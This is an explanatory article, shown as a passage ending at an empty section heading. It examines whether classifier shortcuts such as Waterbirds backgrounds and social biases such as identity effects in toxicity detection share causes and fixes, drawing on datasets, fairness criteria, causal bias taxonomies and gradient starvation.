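# Do harmless spurious correlations and harmful social biases share causes and fixes?

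## Shortcuts, social bias and the claim that they are one problem

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories. It might sort photographs by the kind of bird in them, or online comments by whether they are toxic. Developers build one by collecting examples, attaching the right answer (the label) to each, and letting a learning algorithm adjust a model until its answers match the labels. The examples and their labels are the training data. A feature is anything in an input that the model can use for its answer, such as a patch of blue, the shape of a beak or a single word.

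A model can match the labels without using the features people had in mind. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to Hans, a horse that performed in Germany in the early twentieth century. Hans appeared to do arithmetic, but he was responding to involuntary cues in his trainer's body language. The paper's medical example is pneumonia detection, where models have relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease.

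A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab compares two more cases. Image classifiers change their label for an object when the background changes, and a toxicity classifier gives different scores to "some people are Muslim" and "some people are Christian". The post describes both as reliance on irrelevant features, and classifies the first as a failure of robustness and the second as a failure of fairness. Whether they are one problem matters in practice because research on shortcuts and research on bias have developed largely separately. If they are one problem, a method from either field should work in the other.

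### The terms

The core feature is the part of an input that the task is about, such as the bird in a bird classification task. A spurious correlation is an association between some other feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold when the model is used. For example, waterbirds tend to appear in front of water, but a duck can also stand on a lawn. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a trained model relies on. A dataset can therefore contain a spurious correlation that a given model never uses. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction between what is in the data and what the model does with it.

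A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as gender, race or religion, that generally should not drive a decision. Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats people or content according to social group, where people judge that difference unfair or harmful. The definition includes content because a toxicity classifier may have no information about who wrote a comment. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmark datasets, tests whether a model unfairly treats comments that mention a group, regardless of who wrote them, but not whether it unfairly treats comments written by members of that group.

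A shortcut is defined by which features a model uses, while a social bias is defined by how the model ends up treating groups and by a judgement of that treatment. The definitions therefore don't imply that every social bias comes from a shortcut, so the claim that the two are one problem could be false.

The remaining terms concern training and measurement. Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the model *f* with the lowest average loss over the *n* training examples:

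(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is an input, *y*ᵢ is its label, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The sum has no term for the background of a photograph or the religion mentioned in a comment. If such an attribute correlates with the label, the model may learn to use it, as Jiang and colleagues explain.

An average can also hide where the errors fall. To find them, researchers divide the data into groups of examples that share a label and an attribute. For example, two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, one of which is waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group it handles worst. Researchers have to define the groups by label as well as attribute because, as *WILDS* explains, a model could be equally accurate on comments about two religions while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and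 missing toxic comments about the other.

### Four datasets

Most of the evidence for comparing shortcuts with social biases comes from four datasets. The misleading attribute is unrelated to people in two of them and social in the other two.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the first dataset, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They used oceans and lakes for water, and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land, which left 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images.

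Each MultiNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Because of how crowdworkers produced the data, contradictions often contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". A model can therefore identify many contradictions by spotting a negation word, without comparing the two sentences.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. Sagawa and colleagues used hair colour as the label and gender as the attribute. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men.

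CivilComments is a dataset of comments on online articles. At least ten crowdworkers judged each comment for toxicity, and crowdworkers also marked which identities it mentions. The *WILDS* version tracks eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. One non-toxic example is "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?" Some researchers record only whether a comment mentions any of these identities, which gives four groups when combined with the toxicity label. Others combine each identity separately with the label, which gives 16 groups that overlap because a comment can mention several identities.

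The group counts in the table come from *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025), which uses the merged version of CivilComments. Sagawa and colleagues measured the accuracies for the first three datasets. The accuracies for CivilComments come from *WILDS*, which uses 16 groups.

| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Smallest group in training | How the label shifts with the attribute | Ordinary training: average / worst group |
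|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 56 waterbirds on land, of 4,795 | Waterbirds: 85.2% over water, 1.6% over land | 97.3% / 60.0% |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, entailment or neutral | Negation word in the second sentence | 1,521 entailments with negation, of 206,175 | Contradictions: 76.1% with negation, 30.0% without | 82.5% / 65.7% |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 1,387 blond men, of 162,770 | Blond: 24.2% of women, 2.0% of men | 94.8% / 41.1% |
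| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of an identity | 12,731 toxic comments with no mention, of 269,038 | Toxic: 16.4% with a mention, 7.9% without | 92.2% / 56.0% |

In every row, the last column shows a good average and a much lower figure for the worst group. The average stays high because the worst group is small. A model that got every waterbird on land wrong would lose only 1.2 percentage points on average, and one that got every blond man wrong would lose 0.9. The models of Sagawa and colleagues classified at least 99.9% of the worst group's training examples correctly but did much worse on new ones.

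The exact size of the gap is less certain than its existence. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) also reports results for ordinary training on all four datasets, but with the settings and stopping point chosen by worst-group accuracy on held-out data. Worst-group accuracy was 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, far above the 60.0% and 41.1% in the table. On MultiNLI and CivilComments it was 67.6% and 61.3%, only a little higher than in the table. A good part of the gap on the two image datasets seems to depend on tuning, both for Waterbirds, where the attribute is harmless, and for CelebA, where it is social.

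The four datasets also differ in ways that have little to do with whether the attribute is social, such as the strength of the correlation. By Hill and colleagues' counts, a rule that used only the background would classify 95% of the Waterbirds training images correctly. In CelebA and CivilComments, a rule that used only the attribute would do no better than always guessing the more common label, because most women in CelebA are not blond and most comments that mention an identity are not toxic. In these two datasets, the attribute can only shift a prediction that the model makes from other features. MultiNLI falls in between, because negation is a strong sign of contradiction but appears in few of the pairs. If a method worked on Waterbirds and failed on CivilComments, the cause might be the strength of the correlation and not its social content.

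The group at risk also differs in size. The usual worry about CivilComments is that a model will flag harmless comments because they mention an identity. In the version that merges the identities, there are 90,337 such comments in the training data, a third of the total, whereas waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the Waterbirds training images. Single identities are rarer (comments that mention Black people are under 4% of the training data), but it is less accurate to describe the group at risk in CivilComments as a few exceptions that a model can get wrong with little effect on its average accuracy.

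The errors on CivilComments also don't all go in the same direction. The ordinary model in *WILDS* was only 57.4% accurate on toxic comments that mention other religions, so it often labeled toxic comments there as non-toxic. Toxic comments are a minority of the data, and the model did worse on them in general. *WILDS* also leaves open the possibility that some groups may be harder to classify, for instance because annotators disagree more often about comments that mention them. Other results do match the usual worry. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) found the lowest accuracy, 44.0%, on non-toxic comments that mention Black people, compared with 56.5% for waterbirds on land. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained an ordinary model on comments from the same source. Its error rate on comments mentioning white people was about four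 times its rate on comments that mention no identity, though that estimate rests on 276 test comments.

CelebA is a good test of whether a model relies on gender, but a weaker test of social bias in the full sense, which includes a judgement of unfairness or harm. Although gender is a protected attribute, predicting someone's hair colour is not a decision about them, and a wrong answer does them very little harm.

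Even so, the comparison is possible because researchers have run the same methods on both kinds of data for years. Sagawa and colleagues introduced their training method, Group DRO, on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods on those three datasets and CivilComments, and Hill and colleagues used all four again in 2025. The results do not always separate harmless attributes from social ones. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), a fix that needs fewer annotations nearly matched a stronger method on Waterbirds and CivilComments but trailed it on CelebA and MultiNLI. Each pair contains one dataset with a harmless attribute and one with a social attribute.

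### The claim as four premises

The idea that one toolkit serves both problems is easier to test as an argument in four steps:

1. A harmless shortcut and a social bias are both reliance on a non-core feature.
2. The same learning process causes both.
3. The same methods detect both.
4. The same methods fix both.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* states the claim most plainly. It argues that some biases reflect patterns in the world that people do not want a model to reproduce. Its example is a credit scoring system that relies on race or gender. People may object to a model using such a pattern for different reasons than they object to it using a bird's background, but "the differences from a technical perspective are small". The survey therefore concludes that researchers can use shortcut methods against bias and adapt many bias methods to shortcuts. It cites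 work on reducing gender bias as an example but does not run its own test. This conclusion is the fourth premise, and the survey supports it mostly with the first.

Others make weaker claims. Idrissi and colleagues say worst-group accuracy is related to building fair classifiers, since the groups may have societal importance. Jiang and colleagues say consistent performance across groups is closely related to fairness. Neither claim implies that spurious correlations and social biases have the same causes.

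Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, defend some correlations that others would call spurious as useful defaults when context is missing. Their examples are world knowledge and common sense, such as the assumption that people are happy to receive a gift. A social stereotype can also work as a default, but few people would want a model to use it as one. Anyone who accepts the defence but objects to stereotypes has a reason to treat the two kinds of correlation differently, even where the same technique would remove both.

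The premises can also fail separately. Suppose that annotators wrongly mark harmless comments in one dialect as toxic. A model that learned their labels faithfully would be biased because the labels are wrong, not because it relied on a correlation that breaks down outside the training data. The second premise would be false for that case, and probably the fourth as well, because a method that balances groups takes the labels as given. A fix might also work on both problems even if they have different causes. For example, giving more weight to a group on which the model performs poorly could raise accuracy for that group whether the model had ignored it because it was rare or because its examples were hard. A shared fix is therefore weak evidence for a shared cause, and the second premise needs separate evidence.

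## When a correlation is spurious and when it is harmful

Describing both harmless shortcuts and social biases as reliance on a non-core feature combines two separate questions. The first is whether the correlation will still hold when people use the model, which is a matter of fact, though developers often have to guess. The second is whether it is acceptable for the model to use the correlation, which developers cannot settle with data alone. The answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other, so there are four possible combinations.

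| | Acceptable to use | Objectionable to use |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to hold in use | Age as a sign of Alzheimer's disease | Gender as a sign of occupation, such as nursing |
| Likely to fail in use | Water as a sign of a waterbird | A chest drain as a sign of a collapsed lung |

### Four hard cases

Nobody is wronged when a model uses water to recognise a duck, but it is less obvious that the correlation will fail. Sagawa and colleagues chose the 95% match between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds, but real waterbirds also spend much of their time near water, so the background might help on photographs from a wetland reserve. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that no correlation holds in every setting. Calling one spurious therefore assumes some range of settings, which they find researchers rarely specify.

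Bell and Wang also discuss the link between gender and occupation. An image generator may return mostly women for "nurse" and mostly men for "CEO". Most nurses worldwide are women and most CEOs of S&P 500 companies are men, so the correlation is real and stable, and would probably hold in new data. People could still reasonably criticise the generator for reinforcing a stereotype. Toxicity detection is similar. Minority groups attract a great deal of online abuse, so the correlation that leads models to flag harmless comments about them is also real.

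It is sometimes appropriate for a model to use a protected attribute. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) consider a model that predicts patient outcomes from brain scans. Age is a recognised risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, and this link will still hold when the model is used in a clinic. Forcing the model to ignore signs of age would make its predictions worse. They suggest that developers might even need to supply the patient's age if the model could not infer it from the scan.

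The chest drain is the hardest case to classify. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a drain, a tube visible on X-rays, so a model can find many cases by finding the tube. It will then do worse on untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis is most useful. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.85 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without them, where 0.5 means the model ranks sick and healthy patients at random and 1 means it ranks them perfectly.

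In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) found that chest drains, which don't look like a social feature, explain much of a gap in model performance between male and female patients that earlier studies had reported without explaining. In CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, 23.0% of men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. In NIH-CXR14, another collection, 49.5% of men with a pneumothorax had one, compared with 42.8% of women. A drain raised the model's confidence in a pneumothorax for both sexes, whether or not the patient had the condition. We would therefore expect more false alarms for men in CheXpert and more missed cases among women in NIH-CXR14.

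Olesen and colleagues then tested the model on CheXpert patients. Its performance differed significantly between the sexes when drains appeared at their natural frequency (p < 0.001), but not when drains were equally common in both sexes (p > 0.1). A gap may have remained, and the patients also differed in their other illnesses, which the researchers did not investigate further. Still, biology seems a less likely explanation. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) found that cropping the breasts out of the images did not close the gaps, and that the gaps varied between datasets, which is hard to explain by differences between bodies.

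Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023) review similar cases in *"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence* and conclude that shortcuts can bias a model against a group even when no protected attribute is among its inputs. This is good evidence that the same fixes can apply to harmless correlations and harmful biases, at least for cases of this kind. Olesen and colleagues recommend targeting the shortcut directly, because methods that equalise performance between groups often do so by making the model worse for the group it served better. Researchers still use the correlation between chest drains and pneumothorax to study fixes for shortcuts. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trains models on data in which 75% of pneumothorax cases have a drain, and tests them on data in which the two are unrelated.

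### What researchers mean by "spurious"

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one in which neither variable causes the other. Such a correlation can be stable and useful. In Bell and Wang's example, the tides and the brightness of the night sky both depend on the moon, so a model could predict one fairly well from the other.

Machine learning researchers seldom define "spurious" causally. Bell and Wang examined 287 papers and found 12 with a causal definition. The others mostly gave practical reasons for objecting to a correlation, and some gave more than one. In 126 papers the reason was that the correlation does not generalise to new data, in 104 that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it is harmful, and in 53 that a human would not use it. More than a quarter of the 287 papers therefore treat harm as part of what makes a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang found the papers by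 searching for terms such as "spurious correlation" and "shortcut", so the counts are weak evidence about fairness research as a whole.

Schwartz and Stanovsky distinguish three senses in research on language:

- The correlation has no apparent reason behind it. In one dataset of sentence pairs, for example, the words "cat" and "sleeping" are associated with contradiction.
- The correlation does not carry over to new contexts.
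- Every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because some context can always change what the word implies. "Amazing" usually signals a positive review, but not in "not amazing" or in a sarcastic one.

None of these senses of "spurious" involves harm. A stereotype that is true on average and holds in new text is spurious only in the third sense, which also applies to "amazing". Anyone who objects to the stereotype therefore needs a reason besides its being spurious.

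### A worked example

Suppose that half of all examples are positive and half are negative. A core cue agrees with the label 80% of the time, and an attribute agrees with it 90% of the time. Given the label, the two are independent, so an error in one makes an error in the other no more or less likely. Write *c* for the core cue, *a* for the attribute and *y* for the label, each with the value +1 or −1. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of a positive label:

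ln [P(*y* = +1 | *c*, *a*) / P(*y* = −1 | *c*, *a*)] = *c* · ln(0.8/0.2) + *a* · ln(0.9/0.1) = *c* · ln 4 + *a* · ln 9

Since ln 9 (about 2.20) is larger than ln 4 (about 1.39), the attribute outweighs the core cue whenever the two disagree, so the best predictor always predicts the label that the attribute indicates. The core cue affects only the predictor's confidence, which is 97% when the two agree and 69% when they disagree.

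| Core cue | Attribute | Examples per 1,000 | Predictor that follows the attribute | Predictor that follows the core cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 720 | Right | Right |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | Right | Wrong |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | Wrong | Right |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Wrong | Wrong |

Following the attribute gives 90% accuracy overall, but 0% on the examples where the attribute and the label disagree. Following the core cue gives 80% both overall and on those examples. More training data would not help, because following the attribute is the best strategy on this distribution.

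Now suppose the developers drop the attribute. If the correlation vanishes in use, so that the attribute agrees with the label only half the time, accuracy rises from 50% to 80%. If the correlation persists, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. Dropping the attribute helps if it agrees with the label less than 80% of the time in use, and hurts if it agrees more often.

The calculation is the same whether the attribute is a background or a person's gender, but how people should regard the ten-point loss when the correlation persists depends on the case. The loss has no benefit when the correlation is between age and Alzheimer's disease, but many people would accept it in hiring to avoid judging applicants by gender.

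Dropping an attribute is also harder in practice than in the example. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) note in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a model can often predict a protected attribute from other features, so deleting it from the inputs does not stop the model from using that information.

### Demographic parity, equalised odds and worst-group accuracy

Fairness researchers have their own criteria for how a model may treat groups. Demographic parity requires the model to give positive predictions equally often to each group. With *ŷ* for the prediction:

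P(*ŷ* = +1 | *a* = +1) = P(*ŷ* = +1 | *a* = −1)

Equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, makes the same comparison only among examples with the same true label:

P(*ŷ* = +1 | *a* = +1, *y*) = P(*ŷ* = +1 | *a* = −1, *y*), for *y* = +1 and for *y* = −1

The model must then have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in both groups. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

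The criteria can give very different results when applied to the example. Each gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the two sides of the equation. A gap of zero satisfies the criterion.

| Predictor | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the attribute | 90% | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| Follows the core cue | 80% | 80% | 48 | 0 |
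| Always right | 100% | 100% | 80 | 0 |
| Always answers "positive" | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

In the example, 90% of one group is positive and only 10% of the other, so the predictor that is always right badly violates demographic parity. No predictor that uses the two cues can satisfy demographic parity and score above about 57%. Hardt and colleagues object to the criterion because it can rule out a perfect predictor. They also object that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates match.

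Equalised odds allows perfect predictions, but it also allows useless ones, as the last row shows. Requiring high worst-group accuracy rules out the useless ones. Both measures use the same groups, but equalised odds compares groups with each other, while worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on one group and 99% accurate on the other three. It has the same worst-group accuracy as the predictor that follows the core cue, but it violates equalised odds. Lowering the other three accuracies to 80% would satisfy equalised odds without helping anyone.

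Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, prove a connection between equalised odds and robustness. A model's average error in use is a weighted average of its errors on the four groups. If the correlation between attribute and label changes while the share of positive labels stays the same, weight shifts only between groups with the same label. Under a strict form of equalised odds, which covers the model's scores as well as its final answers, those groups have the same average error, so the shift doesn't change the model's overall average error. This is why the predictor that follows the core cue scores 80% whether the correlation persists or vanishes.

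The proof assumes that the label and the attribute both shape the input, as disease and sex both affect an X-ray. Makar and D'Amour then show that the best predictor with stable error satisfies equalised odds, under the further assumption that the model can recover the signs of disease separately from the signs of the attribute. They think this is plausible for pneumonia and sex. It is less plausible for heart conditions and age, because the same condition looks very different on a child's electrocardiogram and on an adult's. They also show that the best predictor with stable error violates demographic parity whenever the label and the attribute are correlated. Whether a robust predictor is also fair therefore depends on the fairness criterion.

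Their experiment resembles the worked example. They sampled CheXpert so that 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. The ordinary model did best on test data with the same imbalance, and its performance fell quickly as they weakened or reversed the correlation. A method designed for robustness came closer to equalised odds than one designed to enforce it directly. This is evidence that the same methods can address both problems, although the researchers created the correlation by leaving patients out.

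### Where the correlation comes from

None of these criteria depends on why the attribute and the label are correlated. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because they use only the labels, the attributes and the predictions, and prove that no oblivious test can distinguish between certain situations that have different causes and that people might judge differently. Worst-group accuracy has the same limitation.

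Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, start from the causes instead. They divide the input into *X*_Z, the features that an underlying condition *Z* produces, and *X*_A, the features that an attribute *A* produces. In a photograph of a skin lesion, *X*_Z might be the lesion and *X*_A the pigmentation of the skin around it. The label *Y* is a record of *Z* and may contain errors. A distribution is unbiased if *X*_A adds nothing to *X*_Z as a guide to the label:

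P(*Y* | *X*_Z, *X*_A) = P(*Y* | *X*_Z)

The worked example fails this test. When the core cue is positive, the probability of a positive label is 80%. It rises to 97% if the attribute is also positive and falls to 31% if the attribute is negative.

This definition is about the data, so it describes what a model would learn under ideal conditions and does not cover every shortcut. In Waterbirds, the bird's species determines the label, so a model that could identify the species in every image would gain nothing from the background. If a model still uses the background, the cause is how it learns from a limited number of images.

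Jones and Glocker identify three basic ways a distribution can become biased. In a presentation disparity, the same condition looks different in different groups. In a prevalence disparity, the condition is more common in one group. In an annotation disparity, people or software label the groups by different standards. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones and colleagues give two examples of each, one they consider fair and one they consider unfair.

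| Disparity | What differs between groups | Fair example | Unfair example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | P(*X*_Z given *Z* and *A*) | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because of breast density | Clinics in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of disease |
| Prevalence | P(*Z* given *A*) | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to dermatology clinics distorts how common a disease appears to be in each racial group |
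| Annotation | P(*Y* given *Z* and *A*) | Doctors consider a patient's age when they diagnose osteoporosis | Software labels scans from written reports, and does so less accurately in some languages |

The two examples in each row can produce data with the same structure, so no statistical test on the data could distinguish them. The remedy for an unfair disparity depends on which kind it is. Rebalancing the data can in principle fix a prevalence disparity. Jones and colleagues know of no general remedy for a presentation disparity apart from collecting better data, and an annotation disparity may require new labels. Waterbirds has the form of a prevalence disparity because the pasted backgrounds change how common waterbirds are on water, but not what a waterbird looks like or which label it gets. Success on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a method would work on presentation or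 annotation disparities.

Jones and Glocker argue that their approach can turn any fairness problem into a problem of distribution shift, the usual subject of shortcut research. An expert first decides which causal paths are fair. The fairest model is then the one that would perform best on data without the unfair paths. This gives the two problems the same mathematical form, but someone must still decide whether a correlation is acceptable to use. Developers can photograph ducks on lawns to test a bird classifier, but nobody can collect data from a world in which gender and nursing are unrelated. A developer who chooses that world as the target is therefore making a moral judgement.

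Jones and Glocker accept this and call it the "no fair lunch" problem. No model can do best in every setting, and people can always construct opposing causal explanations that fit the same training data equally well. Every method for reducing bias and every metric for measuring it therefore depends on the assumption, stated or not, that some causal paths are fair and others are not.

### Why removing an attribute cannot be both effective and harmless

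The causal account also leads to a result about fair representation learning. These methods train a model so that its internal representation of an input reveals nothing about a protected attribute. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, define two goals for them. A fair representation is effective if it leaves out information about the attribute that ordinary training would have encoded. It is harmless if it keeps everything in the input that helps to predict the label. Let I(*U*; *V*) be the mutual information between *U* and *V*, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The two goals are then:

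- Effective, on the training data: I(*A*; *R*_ordinary) > I(*A*; *R*_fair) = 0
- Harmless, on the test data: I(*Y*; *R*_fair) = I(*Y*; *X*_Z, *X*_A)

The argument that no representation can meet both goals when the training and test data share a distribution has four steps:

1. The fair representation is independent of *A*. Since *X*_A reveals *A*, the representation can depend only on *X*_Z.
2. Ordinary training encodes the features that help to predict the label and ignores the rest. It therefore encodes *X*_A only if *X*_A adds something to *X*_Z, which means that the training distribution is biased. A fair representation can be effective only in that case.
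3. The information in the whole input is I(*Y*; *X*_Z) + I(*Y*; *X*_A | *X*_Z). A representation that depends only on *X*_Z can supply at most the first term, so it is harmless only if the second term is zero. That means that the test distribution is unbiased.
4. If the two distributions are the same, that distribution would have to be both biased and unbiased, which is impossible.

In the worked example, the two cues together carry about 0.64 bits of information about the label, and the core cue alone carries 0.28. A representation without the attribute therefore loses more than half of the useful information on data like the training data. The real loss could be larger, because a representation that kept the core cue unchanged would still reveal something about the attribute. Both the cue and the attribute track the label, so the core cue is positive for 74% of one group and 26% of the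 other.

Steps 1 and 2 need qualification. In step 1, a quantity can depend on *X*_A and still be independent of *A*. One example is whether the two cues in the worked example agree, although there it carries no information about the label. Step 2 assumes that ordinary training has enough data to ignore useless features. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that without enough data, a fair representation might help even when the distribution stays the same.

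They also tested the result on eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, drawn from five medical image datasets. When they trained and tested on the same unaltered data, fair representation learning never clearly beat ordinary training for either group and was sometimes worse. They treated the unaltered data as unbiased, so this supports the claim that there is nothing to gain in that situation, but doesn't measure the loss on biased data. When they added bias to the training data only, the method helped in some cases, depending partly on how easily a model could tell the groups apart.

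The argument applies equally when *A* is not a social attribute, as with a model that must ignore backgrounds. It also affects how researchers should test methods for removing an attribute, including those that erase a concept from a trained model. If the test data have the same correlation as the training data, a method that successfully removes a useful attribute will tend to look worse than ordinary training.

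### Schwartz and Stanovsky's exception for social bias

If a correlation still holds when a model is in use, the reason for removing it must be something other than accuracy. Schwartz and Stanovsky defend many such correlations as useful defaults and generally object to balancing them out of a dataset.

They make an exception for social bias, such as a link between a profession and a gender, because it can cause harm, especially in commercial products such as machine translation and automated financial decisions. They do not argue that stereotypes are weaker or less stable than other defaults, so the exception depends entirely on a judgement about harm, and someone has to decide which correlations it covers. Including every correlation with a protected attribute would be too broad, since that would cover the correlation between age and Alzheimer's disease.

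For the correlations that it does cover, Schwartz and Stanovsky drop their objection to balancing the dataset, but they still doubt that balancing is enough. They give an example of four short reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. The individual words are balanced, since each appears equally often with both labels. A model could still memorise the pairs and then wrongly classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing every combination of words would leave nothing to learn. Similarly, a dataset that balanced gender against the name of each profession could still contain the stereotype in combinations of other words.

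One proposal is to let models abstain or ask for more context when the input does not determine the answer. For example, a translation system that has to choose a gender for "the nurse" could ask the user for the nurse's gender. The system could then keep its statistical knowledge about nurses without applying it to a particular person.

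## Evidence that the same learning process produces both

The second premise is that the same learning process causes both harmless shortcuts and social biases. Most of the models discussed so far learn by gradient descent. The algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss on some training examples. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many thousands of times. The size of each move depends on the inputs, the labels and the model's current answers. Nothing in the calculation records whether a feature is a lake or a person's skin colour.

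### Why an easy feature comes first

A toy example in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) illustrates the first steps. Each input has two numbers: a core feature of strength β_c that always matches the label, and an attribute of strength β_s that matches it in a fraction α of the examples. A linear model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results.

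With the logistic loss, a standard penalty for two-way classification, each example moves the weights in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model currently gives to the correct label. If the weights start at zero, *p* is ½ for every example, so the first step moves the two weights in proportion to:

- Core feature: ½ · β_c
- Attribute: ½ · β_s · (2α − 1)

The factor 2α − 1 appears because the attribute's weight increases on the fraction α of examples where it matches the label and decreases on the rest. Its weight grows faster than the core feature's whenever β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. If the attribute matches 95% of the labels, as the background does in Waterbirds, it has to be about 11% stronger than the core feature for this to happen. At 60%, it has to be five times as strong. In experiments with linear models on this kind of data, the highest loss on minority examples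 changed roughly where the condition predicts.

The factor 1 − *p* explains why the core feature may then remain poorly learned. Suppose that 95 of 100 bird photographs have the expected background. At the start, each photograph contributes a push of ½ towards the core feature, for a total of 50. A model that used only the background would settle at about 95% confidence, where the push on the background's weight from the 95 ordinary photographs (95 × 0.05) equals the opposite push from the 5 exceptions (5 × 0.95). The total push towards the core feature is then 9.5, less than a fifth of the initial total, and half of it comes from the five exceptions. A large network can also reduce the loss on those five by memorising them, which fits the near-perfect training accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues found on the worst group.

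*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation". In one test, the researchers brightened every dog photograph and darkened every cat photograph, trained a network on these images, and tested it on unaltered ones. They concluded that the brightness cue had starved the other features. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) later proved a version of the effect for a simplified network with two features, in which strengthening the dominant feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The paper adds that when the dominant feature still works on new data, starvation can help by keeping the network from learning weaker features that would lead it to overfit.

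Both the toy example and the 2020 proof concern models that are linear or nearly so. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a two-layer nonlinear network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a long list of values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither value alone helps predict it. The third value is the shortcut, and it matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. They proved that when λ is small enough relative to the length of the list, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut matches the label and 0% on the others. This happens even when there is enough data for the network to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent.

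In the proof, both features grow at first, but the shortcut has a much larger head start. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, the core feature almost stops growing.

LaBonte and Muthukumar found that when exceptions were more common (larger λ), their simulated network eventually learned the true rule, although some of its neurons retained the shortcut. They also derived a formula for an idealised single neuron, in which the core feature always eventually overtakes the shortcut. If the core weight starts at 0.01, this takes about 13 units of time when 10% of examples are exceptions and about 59 when 1% are. Rarer exceptions lengthen the delay in the same way whether they are ducks on lawns or blond men.

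### Predictive features and available features

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that the toy condition combines. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. The researchers generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right less often, then amplified the shortcut to make it more available. With enough amplification, networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and sometimes more than on the core feature. Deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut.

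In images, a feature's availability can depend on its size. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. A standard image network (ResNet-18) relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable guide. This may help explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the bird does.

In their theory, linear networks have no availability bias. This is consistent with the toy example because the theory concerns the function the network ends up with, while the toy example concerns which weight grows first and how high the loss on minority examples rises during training.

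The amount of training data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The total length is:

(bits to describe the model) + *N* × (extra bits per example because the model predicts imperfectly)

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 extra bits per example, while the core feature takes 1,100 bits and needs 0.1. The shortcut gives the shorter total description up to 2,500 examples, and the core feature does beyond that. With still more data, a learner may switch again, to complicated cues that identify where an example came from and fail on examples from elsewhere. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on coloured, watermarked digits changed features in the order the theory predicts. More data therefore helps when the shortcut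 is easy to learn but less predictive than the core feature, which was not true of the attribute in the earlier example with 80% and 90% cues.

### The equal-cues experiment

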